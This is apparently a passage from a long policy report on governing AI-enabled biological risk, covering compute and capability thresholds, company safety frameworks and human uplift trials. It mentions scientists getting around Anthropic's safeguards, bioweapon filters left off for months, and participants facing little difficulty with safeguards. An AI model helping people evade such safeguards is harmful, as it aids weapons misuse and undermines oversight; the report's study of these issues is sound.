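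The order left another gap because its lower trigger applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. Epoch AI pointed out that a large language model could learn from every known protein sequence while most of its training data was ordinary text. Such a model could be trained with almost 10^26 operations, nearly a thousand times the lower trigger, without its developer having to report it.

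These objections are much stronger for biological AI tools than for general-purpose models. Frontier developers use broadly similar methods, and more compute has usually meant more ability, so a compute threshold can at least identify the models that deserve a closer look. The methods behind biological tools vary more. The leading protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as the leading specialized models such as AlphaFold, according to Epoch AI, but this difference has little to do with how dangerous they are. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that policies designed mainly for chatbots may do little about the risks from biological tools.

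### What DHS and outside experts recommended

The order required DHS to assess how people might misuse AI to make biological and other weapons, and to recommend ways to oversee the models. DHS finished its report in April 2024 and published it that June. According to the trade press, its recommendations covered what models could say or do and who could use them, and did not include a compute threshold.

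For language models, DHS wanted the government to develop standard sets of test questions, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". These would be a kind of capability threshold, but FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* found it unclear what the recommendation would involve in practice. An answer that is dangerous in an expert's hands might be useless to a beginner, so someone would still have to decide which users to set the thresholds for.

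For biological tools, DHS instead recommended stricter standards for access to high-risk tools, as MeriTalk reported, and guidance that would let developers decide separately whether to release a model's code and its weights. It also wanted criteria for keeping some sensitive biological data out of public databases that AI developers use for training, and a standard framework for testing models before release. The recommendations were not binding, according to Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024), though DHS expected them to shape later policy.

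In August 2024, Bloomfield and colleagues called in *Science* for governments to require evaluation before release, but only for the riskiest biological models. Most biological models will never help anyone cause a pandemic, and testing all of them would burden academic groups for little gain. The proposal is difficult to apply because officials would have to identify the riskiest models before anyone has tested them.

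The Johns Hopkins center proposed a way to do this in December 2024. The US AI Safety Institute, the body within NIST that later became CAISI, had asked for advice on chemical and biological models. The center replied that compute was "only one part of the equation" and recommended closer scrutiny of a biological model if any of three things was true:

- its developer claimed that it had a capability of concern, such as designing virus variants that evade immunity;
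- it had trained on highly sensitive biological data, such as data on what makes a potential pandemic pathogen transmissible;
- it had used more than 10^23 FLOP.

The center suggested that scrutiny could start with a review on paper, which would help decide which models needed testing. It also suggested reviewing some models before anyone built them, as the 2024 policy did for dangerous pathogen research, and extending such reviews to privately funded work. It expected that the vast majority of biological models would face no restrictions on publishing their weights.

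The three triggers would catch some models that a compute threshold misses, including small ones trained on dangerous data. However, the first trigger relies on what developers choose to claim. Scientists who want others to use their model have a reason to advertise its capabilities, but they might disclose less if a claim led to a review. The center warned that many developers may be reluctant to test for dangerous capabilities because of the stigma. The data trigger has a similar problem because officials would need tools to check what a model had trained on. The center wanted the institute to develop those tools.

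Rivera goes further, proposing that policymakers replace compute thresholds for AI oversight with capability thresholds that CAISI would develop with scientists and companies. But Rivera acknowledges that few suitable tests of biological models exist, and experts disagree about what they should look like. Rivera wants tests modeled on uplift trials, to show whether a biological tool could help a non-expert design something harmful. The Johns Hopkins center thinks such trials are a poor fit for biological models used on their own. It is more worried that these models will produce knowledge nobody had before, and sees no obvious comparison group for a trial. Until this is settled, there is a good case for keeping compute as one trigger among several, since it is the easiest for outsiders to check.

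### What outlived the order

Several projects begun under the order outlasted it. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up soon after the order, became CAISI. The National Academies completed *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, the study of AI and biosecurity that the order had requested. Rivera draws on it for examples of capabilities that should trigger review, such as predicting from a pathogen's genetic sequence how easily it spreads. The order also told agencies that fund life-science research to require grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders, and the White House's November 2026 policy on DNA synthesis works in much the same way.

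Compute thresholds also remained in use, mostly as the kind of first filter that Koessler and colleagues had recommended. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, uses the order's general figure of 10^26 operations, including compute the developer uses for later fine-tuning. Anthropic has proposed a filter of 10^25 FLOP for a federal framework.

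The separate trigger for biological models has had less influence. California's law has no equivalent. The European Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act use 10^23 FLOP to help identify general-purpose models, but also require that a model can generate language or turn text into images or video. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law for Now* points out that this seems to exclude biological models that meet the compute threshold, even though biological risks are among the Act's concerns.

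## 2023 to 2026: how AI companies set biological thresholds

AI companies began writing capability thresholds in 2023, around the time the federal government chose compute as the basis for its own thresholds. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the original principle as a set of if-then commitments, under which Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards if a model could do certain things, such as help someone create dangerous weapons.

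OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its *Preparedness Framework*. Under that version, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its residual risk, scored after safeguards, was "medium" or lower. The April 2025 version sets thresholds for capability instead. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards sufficiently minimize the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" needs such safeguards during development. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024.

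The companies revise these documents often. Google's framework reached version 3.1 in April 2026, and Anthropic's policy reached version 3.4 in July. In May, OpenAI added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how it complies with new laws, though OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly date from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

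### The current thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. OpenAI's Tier 2 and Tier 3 use the same wording as the High and Critical levels in its Preparedness Framework. Google has a "critical capability level" and, since April 2026, a lower "tracked capability level" for less severe harm. The table compares these thresholds, using Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

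| Threshold | Who gets help | Harm | Compared with | What the company does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Not stated | Maintains at least its "ASL-3" protections |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs | Novel weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Extends protections of at least that strength to more uses; advises policymakers |
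| OpenAI Tier 2 (High) | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 | Reduces the risk sufficiently before deployment |
| OpenAI Tier 3 (Critical) | An expert, or nobody if the model can do the work itself | A highly dangerous novel threat, or full production of a regulated or novel one | Not stated | Also applies safeguards during development |
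| Google tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | Significant harm | A world without generative AI | Assesses residual risk before wide release |
| Google critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | Severe harm | A world without generative AI | Also writes a safety case; recommends stronger security for the weights |

AI Safety Level (ASL) is Anthropic's name for a group of safeguards. The ASL-3 safeguards include classifiers, which are separate AI filters that look for dangerous questions and answers, and security measures against theft of the model's weights. A safety case is a written argument that the company has reduced a risk to an acceptable level.

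No current threshold specifically addresses help to a government's weapons program. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state program. Its 2026 definitions refer to teams instead, though a team with millions of dollars could work for a government.

The harms differ by several orders of magnitude. OpenAI defines severe harm to include an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic compares the harm for CB-2 to that of COVID-19, which killed millions of people. Google distinguishes severe harm from significant harm but gives no number for either.

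The baselines also differ. By 2023, chatbots could answer many questions about biology, while the tools of 2021 mostly could not. A model no better than the best chatbots of 2023 might count as helpful under OpenAI's definition but would offer no improvement over Anthropic's baseline for CB-2. A fixed date at least keeps the baseline from rising with each new release.

Unlike the others, Google's critical level requires uplift that results in additional *expected* harm, so it depends partly on how many people attempt an attack. In the terms used earlier, it is a capability threshold that includes part of a risk threshold. Suppose that a model raises a beginner's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. The model would add one successful attack per century if ten beginners try each year, and one per year if 1,000 try. OpenAI's Tier 2 would treat these cases alike because the help to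 each person is the same, but Google's critical level might not.

This might explain some of the differences between the companies' results. OpenAI and Anthropic both treat their leading models as having crossed the threshold for helping beginners with known weapons. But Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in July 2026 that Google had not yet reached its critical level. Google's models may be less capable in this area, or its threshold may be higher. A federal agency that received all three results could not tell which without testing the models itself.

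### When a company cannot rule a threshold out

Tests of dangerous capabilities are better at showing that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. A model that cannot answer basic questions about laboratory work probably cannot guide a beginner through a difficult project, but a model that answers them all might still be unable to do so. OpenAI says some of its own tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. The company also treats each measurement as a lower bound, since users may later find better ways to draw out a model's capabilities.

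As its models improve, a company reaches a stage where it can no longer show that they are below the threshold but has no proof that they are above it. Anthropic and OpenAI both reached this stage in 2025.

Anthropic was the first company to reach this point, with Claude Opus 4. Since October 2024, its policy had required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, and every earlier Anthropic model had passed. In May 2025, Anthropic decided that it could not make that case for Opus 4, partly because people who used the model in a trial did better than people with only the internet. It had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it still released the model with ASL-3 protections. It ruled out the need for ASL-4 and released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2.

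On May 14, eight days before the release, Anthropic also changed its ASL-3 security standard so that the standard no longer covered attacks by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting around the safeguards, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to that danger. This is a reasonable argument about beginners, but the company still narrowed the safeguard shortly before it had to apply it. A federal rule would need to settle who can make such a change and how close to a release they can make it.

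OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a beginner cause severe biological harm, which was its definition of High, but it treated the model as High as a precaution and turned on the corresponding safeguards. Its 2026 governance document cites this as an example of its practice of leaving safety margins.

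The "cannot rule out" standard puts the burden of proof on the developer, and it let both companies act before experts had agreed on how dangerous the models were. But if the models were in fact below the threshold, biologists lost some legitimate help for no benefit. The standard also becomes less useful once no available test can rule out a capability, because every new model then gets the same classification and officials can't use it to tell which models are more dangerous.

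Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels to get warning before a model reaches a critical level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response. If Google concludes that the model is still far from that level, the response may include moving the alert threshold. Sometimes this will be correct, because the original threshold was too sensitive. But an outsider would have trouble distinguishing such a correction from a company raising a limit that it was about to exceed.

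Even a numerical threshold leaves room for judgment, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-Rosalind-6 show. In October 2026, OpenAI released this model, designed for biology and drug development, to organizations it approves. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers tests on laboratory protocols, troubleshooting, virology and knowledge relevant to biological risk. On the knowledge test, which OpenAI built with Gryphon Scientific (the firm that did the 2016 gain-of-function analysis), a score of 80% suggests High capability. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the model scored 78.3%, based on its most frequent answer over 32 attempts.

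The model had also refused to answer some questions, and a model that refuses may still know the answer. OpenAI therefore calculated a second score that counted every refusal as correct. That score was 85.0%, which moved the model from below the 80% line to above it. OpenAI chose this more cautious method, under which the model exceeded the indicators for High in three of four evaluations, and kept the High classification. A federal standard that gave only the 80% figure would let each company decide how to count refusals.

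### Claude Opus 5.5, CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's view of CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, became firmer in the year after Opus 4. According to *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic judged in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had likely crossed CB-1, partly because the model could give specific information that saved even experts a lot of time. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

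The part about CB-1 changed little in practice, since Anthropic had already committed to keeping or improving its ASL-3 protections. The part about CB-2 mattered more because, if Opus 5.5 had reached that threshold, Anthropic would have had to extend its protections to more kinds of use, which could have affected more researchers. It would also have had to identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon and give policymakers recommendations for detecting them.

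A model reaches Anthropic's CB-2 threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to develop a novel weapon from start to finish without recruiting a leading specialist, of whom there might be a few hundred. Anthropic calls this functionally substituting for scarce human expertise. With only the AI models of 2023, the team would have to recruit such a specialist.

This definition dates from May 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that CB-2 was previously about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and that Anthropic considers the new wording a clarification, not a change of substance. The new wording gives evaluators a more definite question, but assisting an expert is easier than replacing one. A model that halved the time a team needed, but left it dependent on a specialist for one stage, might have met the old definition and would probably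 not meet the new one. Findings from before and after May 2026 are therefore hard to compare.

The burden of proof seems to have moved as well. The 2024 policy required Anthropic to show that a model was far from a threshold. Under version 3.4, Anthropic discusses whether it believes it has crossed one. The company can still act on the possibility that it has, as it did with Opus 4, but the current policy does not require it to. Since there is even less evidence about novel weapons than about known ones, the rule for doubtful cases could easily determine the result.

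The case of the scientists who got around Anthropic's safeguards suggests that skilled users deserve attention before any model reaches CB-2. Anthropic said the scientists' use of its models could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. CB-1 is defined by what a model does for people with basic training, so it does not measure how much a model helps skilled users.

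### Where benefits come in

All three companies mention benefits, but none has a method for measuring them against biological risk.

Anthropic's policy comes closest to the weighing of risks and benefits that a federal framework would need. It requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all of the company's publicly deployed models. In each report, Anthropic must explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks and, if so, why. The policy does not specify which benefits count, who should receive them, or how large they must be. Where Anthropic relies on a comparison with its competitors, the benefits it considers can include its own ability to contribute to safety research and policy. These benefits may be real, but they are hard to verify, and any company could claim similar ones.

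OpenAI's governance document has no such step. OpenAI decides whether the residual risk is acceptable, records its reasons, and does not deploy the model if the risk is too high. This resembles the approach Koessler and colleagues described, in which the benefits influence the acceptable level of risk beforehand. OpenAI does not explain whether or how benefits influenced its own level.

Google considers benefits mainly when deciding how strongly to protect a model's weights. It can accept less security than it recommends for a critical level if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. This is surprising because an open release is the one decision Google cannot reverse. The framework also calls for safeguards proportionate to the risk, to balance safety with innovation, but leaves that balance to Google's judgment.

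Current measurements are far from supporting such a balance, as the results for GPT-Rosalind-6 show. OpenAI tested the model's usefulness as well as its risks. Infobae reported that its score rose from the previous version's 28.9% to 49.6% in medicinal chemistry, from 16.7% to 37.7% in analyzing genomic data, and from 44.0% to 61.3% on tasks that working scientists had contributed. These are large improvements on OpenAI's own tests, but nobody knows how many drugs or vaccines they might lead to, and a score in medicinal chemistry can't be subtracted from a score in risky biological knowledge because the two don't measure the same thing.

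OpenAI dealt with the problem by giving only approved laboratories access to a product that refuses fewer biological questions. This product, GPT-Rosalind-6, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, but it refused 9.4% of the questions on the biological risk test, while Astra refused 29.2%.

### What competitors' behavior allows

Each of the three companies has a provision for the case in which a rival releases an equally dangerous model.

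Anthropic's policy changed the most. Before February 2026, the company had committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The February rewrite separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following on its own. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

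The separation between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry matters most for novel weapons, which CB-2 covers. For CB-1, Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation but does not guarantee it. For CB-2, it recommends that developers make their models hard to misuse or steal, even for well-resourced attackers. That would probably require security close to level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organization RAND. Level 4 is meant to withstand most operations by the most capable state hackers. For its own models, Anthropic promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over a wider range of uses, and does not say it expects to meet the recommendation.

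Anthropic retained some commitments to delay its models. While it has a clear lead over its competitors, it will delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If its competitors can all make such an argument for their own models, it will delay until it matches them. But both commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines by their ability to automate AI research. A model that reached CB-2 without reaching that threshold would trigger neither, however dangerous its biological capabilities. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

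The policy also restricts how Anthropic can use competitors as a justification. If the risk from AI across the industry is high, and Anthropic continues partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish what it knows about its competitors, how that affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument is a major part of its reasoning, the Risk Report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board.

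OpenAI's provision, announced with the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, allows it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The Frontier Governance Framework has no equivalent provision.

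Google treats other companies' models as one of several factors in its ordinary assessment of residual risk. If an equally capable public model has weaker safeguards, Google considers its own release less likely to add much risk. It can also apply less security than it recommends if similar models have less. Its framework requires no special approval or public announcement when these comparisons affect a decision, so outsiders might never learn that they did. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside critique, objects more broadly that the governance section is thin and the framework still depends on internal judgment, though it welcomes the new tracked levels and stronger security.

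Each of the three provisions makes some sense for a single company, but together they could let one careless release weaken safeguards across the industry, even at companies that would have preferred to keep them. Applying them also requires information that companies often lack, because a developer can test a rival's public model but cannot see its internal safeguards or its next model. Anthropic concedes that it will often not know whether its conditions apply.

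Anthropic thinks its industry recommendations would work best if third parties judged the safety arguments of all relevant developers, possibly through national regulation. Google says its recommended security levels will be effective only if the whole field applies them. A federal minimum for safeguards would remove much of the reason for these provisions among US companies, but it would do little about models from abroad.

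### What outside reviewers can see

A company chooses what to include in its public report. It has good reasons to withhold some biological findings, because a detailed account of what a model can do might help someone misuse it. Readers can't see what is withheld, so Anthropic lets outside experts read the full report and publish their opinion of it.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, has carried out such a review of Anthropic's unredacted report on chemical and biological risk. It also evaluates models for other companies, and one of its tests contributed to OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra. In October 2026, OpenAI corrected Astra's result from 61.6% to 59.2% because Astra had used web search in the test and the models it was compared with had not.

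Under the full review process in Anthropic's policy, reviewers can see everything, including sensitive material, except what the company must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They assess whether the report contains enough information and how strong its reasoning is, identify where they disagree with its main claims, and suggest how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. They also assess the redactions, including whether any of the redacted material bears on their disagreements. Reviewers can criticize the company freely but cannot publish confidential information.

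The reviewing organization must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve them. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to its board, so it may already have released the models before anyone outside the company comments on them.

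A full review is mandatory only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that can automate AI research, the same condition that limits Anthropic's commitments to delay. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one in other cases. Reaching CB-1 or CB-2 does not by itself require any outside review, even though biology is likely to be among the most heavily redacted subjects in the public version.

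Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives a reason to want such reviews. Anthropic disclosed that its filters for biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over about 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). It also downgraded a verdict from February. The reporting system worked to the extent that the company disclosed the failure, as its policy requires when its practices depart from an earlier report. But the public description of the safeguards had been wrong for months. A test of the model's capabilities would not have revealed the problem, so an evaluator estimating residual risk has to check whether the safeguards are running.

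### How state laws make the frameworks binding

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) gives some of these promises legal force. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, publish reports on new models, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

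The law defines catastrophic harm but lets each company set its own capability threshold. Catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The law does not specify how much a model must be able to help a beginner before safeguards are necessary, which tests would show this, or how a company should treat an uncertain result. OpenAI's Tier 2 and Google's critical level can therefore both satisfy the law, even though they use different baselines and cover different harms. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also turn company frameworks into legal duties without setting a biological threshold.

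With this approach, legislators do not have to answer a scientific question that experts have not settled, and companies can update their tests without waiting for a new law. It also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a developer can break the law by failing to meet a demanding threshold it set for itself, and a vague one would be harder to violate.

Companies have responded partly by separating their legal documents from their voluntary ones. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53, and notes that its Preparedness Framework may go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. A promise that appears only in a voluntary document may therefore be much harder for California to enforce.

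Companies can also change the binding document. OpenAI plans to publish material updates to its governance framework, with its reasons, within 30 days of making them. If a company weakened a biological threshold, the public would learn of the change and the company's reasons, but the state would have no federal or state standard for rejecting it.

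## 2024 to 2026: testing whether AI helps people do dangerous biology

State laws now hold companies to biological thresholds that the companies wrote themselves, so it matters whether anyone can tell when a model has reached one. Researchers have tested models on written questions, compared plans that people wrote with and without AI, and, in one large trial, put beginners in a laboratory for eight weeks. These methods give very different impressions of how much AI helps.

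### The first planning studies

In January 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They asked 36 people with varying levels of expertise to write plans for a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. The plans written with AI were not significantly better, scoring slightly lower with one of the two models and slightly higher with the other. Participants used public versions of the models and had trouble with refusals, so the study measured the combined effect of the models and their safeguards.

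OpenAI published a similar study the same month, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Some participants had only the internet, and others also had GPT-4. The experts given GPT-4 used a research version with fewer restrictions. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither increase was statistically significant. If the pattern is real, GPT-4 helped the experts more than the students.

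Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed this research in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). They argued that researchers need a sound account of how the harm would occur and a robust way to test it to find out whether AI increases biological risk. They judged the existing studies immature, often speculative and not very transparent, and saw no immediate risk from the models of the time. Their conclusion about the models is now out of date, but some later studies have the same methodological weaknesses.

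### Testing models on virology questions

Both planning studies graded general plans. The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio introduced in 2025, is meant to measure something closer to laboratory skill. It has 322 questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Three dozen leading experts answered portions of it and averaged 22%.

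That score is better than it looks, because each question comes with four to ten statements and the test-taker has to identify all the true ones. Someone guessing at random would get a question right between 1 time in 16 and 1 time in 1,024. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, without help from AI or colleagues. Even so, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) notes that the leading model in 2025 outperformed 94% of the virologists, including on questions in their own specialties. By 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists.

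These results influenced the companies' decisions to add safeguards. But the test gives the model an expert's clear description of a problem and a list of possible answers. A beginner in a laboratory has to notice the problem, describe it well enough to get help, and carry out the solution.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory biology. Earlier hands-on studies had at most ten participants. This trial, run by the nonprofit Active Site, had 153, none with more than two weeks of experience in the main laboratory techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

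The participants had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They worked on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. Staff gave them safety training and goals but no instructions, and they chose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The team registered its main outcome in advance, and the people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

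The main outcome was completing the core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%).

AI may have helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and those who succeeded did so about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. Hong and colleagues also set aside the first task, which tested basic measuring skills, and divided the other four into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of these steps, which means its members were getting further before they failed.

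Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### What four successes against five can show

Too few people finished for the main result to show that AI does not help beginners in the laboratory. If three more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had seven finishers instead of four, compared with five in the other group.

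Suppose that AI doubles a beginner's chance of completing the sequence, from 4% to 8%. A trial of this size would then average about three successes without AI and six with it. The group without AI would have five or more successes about one time in five, and the group with AI would have four or fewer about one time in four. Both would happen in about one trial in 20. This result would therefore be unusual if AI doubled the chance of success, but it doesn't rule out a doubling.

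Hong and colleagues express the same uncertainty as a risk ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. They estimate a ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI reducing a beginner's chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The team had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Given the rates it found without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%.

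The team also combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (Both intervals end at 2.62 by coincidence.) The estimated probability that AI helps at all was 85.5%. The team ran this analysis after seeing that few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. It still makes a very large effect on a typical task unlikely, at least for these models and users.

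AI's effect on a whole project also differs from its effect on one task. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three successive stages, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.9. The team's modeled estimate for the core sequence was much lower, at 1.32, again with a wide interval (0.69 to 2.35). The trial left out further stages that a real attacker would face, including obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it can't show whether AI helps more or less with those.

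### How often the advice was wrong

One explanation for the low success rate is that beginners lacked tacit knowledge of laboratory work. Another is that the models gave them bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the press that the models often gave quick answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, examined this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They compared participants' conversations with the models to the laboratory notebooks, starting with a part of the DNA task that needs no manual skill, in which participants had to work out which of the supplied pieces of DNA to use and how to join them. Mistakes there would ruin even careful work later.

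The original analysis recorded that 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had requested the right ones. But many had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more chose the right pieces but the wrong method. That left 29 people whose attempt could have worked, of whom 12 succeeded.

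The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29), about twice the 21% (12 of 56) calculated from the original count. If all 60 people had reached that stage with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Even so, the higher success rate suggests that poor hands-on skill explains less of the failure than it first seemed to.

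Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and handle badly written questions better than the 2025 models did. They expect more uplift in future trials. This is plausible, but a beginner may still not follow better advice correctly, and nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their colleagues at SecureBio (2026) dispute the other explanation. They argue that inexperience is a weak protection because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They base this on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not on an experiment. The trial offers some support, because more than half of the beginners without AI learned to grow cells, a task the organizers had expected to be hard. But very few participants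 completed the whole sequence, which is evidence against their argument.

### Beginners at a computer

The study by Zhang and colleagues, released in the same month as the laboratory trial, found much larger effects. It compared people using several AI models with people using only the internet, and its 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked at a computer on tasks from eight sets of biology problems, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

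Overall, AI made participants about three and a half times as accurate, raising accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study's summary says 4.16 times, but that figure is an odds ratio. It compares the two groups' odds of answering correctly, which are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The table compares some of the results with those of the laboratory trial.

| Task | Study | With AI | Internet only |
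| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete the core laboratory sequence | Hong and colleagues | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grow cells in the laboratory | Hong and colleagues | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Zhang and colleagues | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| Questions about human pathogens | Zhang and colleagues | 41.3% | 10.4% |
| Long virology design task | Zhang and colleagues | 53.4% | 58.2% |

Beginners with AI did better than experts on three of the four question sets for which the researchers had expert scores. That comparison somewhat favors the beginners, because the experts had strict time limits. The models alone also often did better than beginners using them. On a set of molecular biology questions, for instance, the models scored 49.2% alone, and beginners using them scored 25.3%. The beginners were either asking poor questions or rejecting good answers.

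The long design task in the last row is an exception. Everyone received the scientific paper behind the task, and AI gave no advantage. The researchers suspect this is because participants only had to interpret the key information, not find it. That explanation is uncertain, because some model refusals and an accidental omission from the instructions also affected the task. If the explanation is right, the uplift from AI depends heavily on whether a person already has the right document.

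The study has other limits. Ten people did most of the written tasks, alternating between working with and without AI, and everyone knew which condition they were in. Some participants had experience testing language models, which many beginners would lack.

Another result that got attention was that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past its safeguards. The tasks included ordinary biology questions that a safeguard has no reason to block, so the figure is weaker evidence against the safeguards than it first appears. It still suggests that the safeguards of mid-2025 did little to slow down people working on this mix of problems.

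### Written plans and skilled users

Anthropic's own trials require more than a set of answers but less than a laboratory result. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of steps. The institute listed such a trial for only one of the seven AI developers it compared.

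In the 2025 trial that contributed to Anthropic's precautions for Claude Opus 4, people with the model scored about two and a half times as high as people without it. The groups were so small that one or two unusually capable people could change the average a lot.

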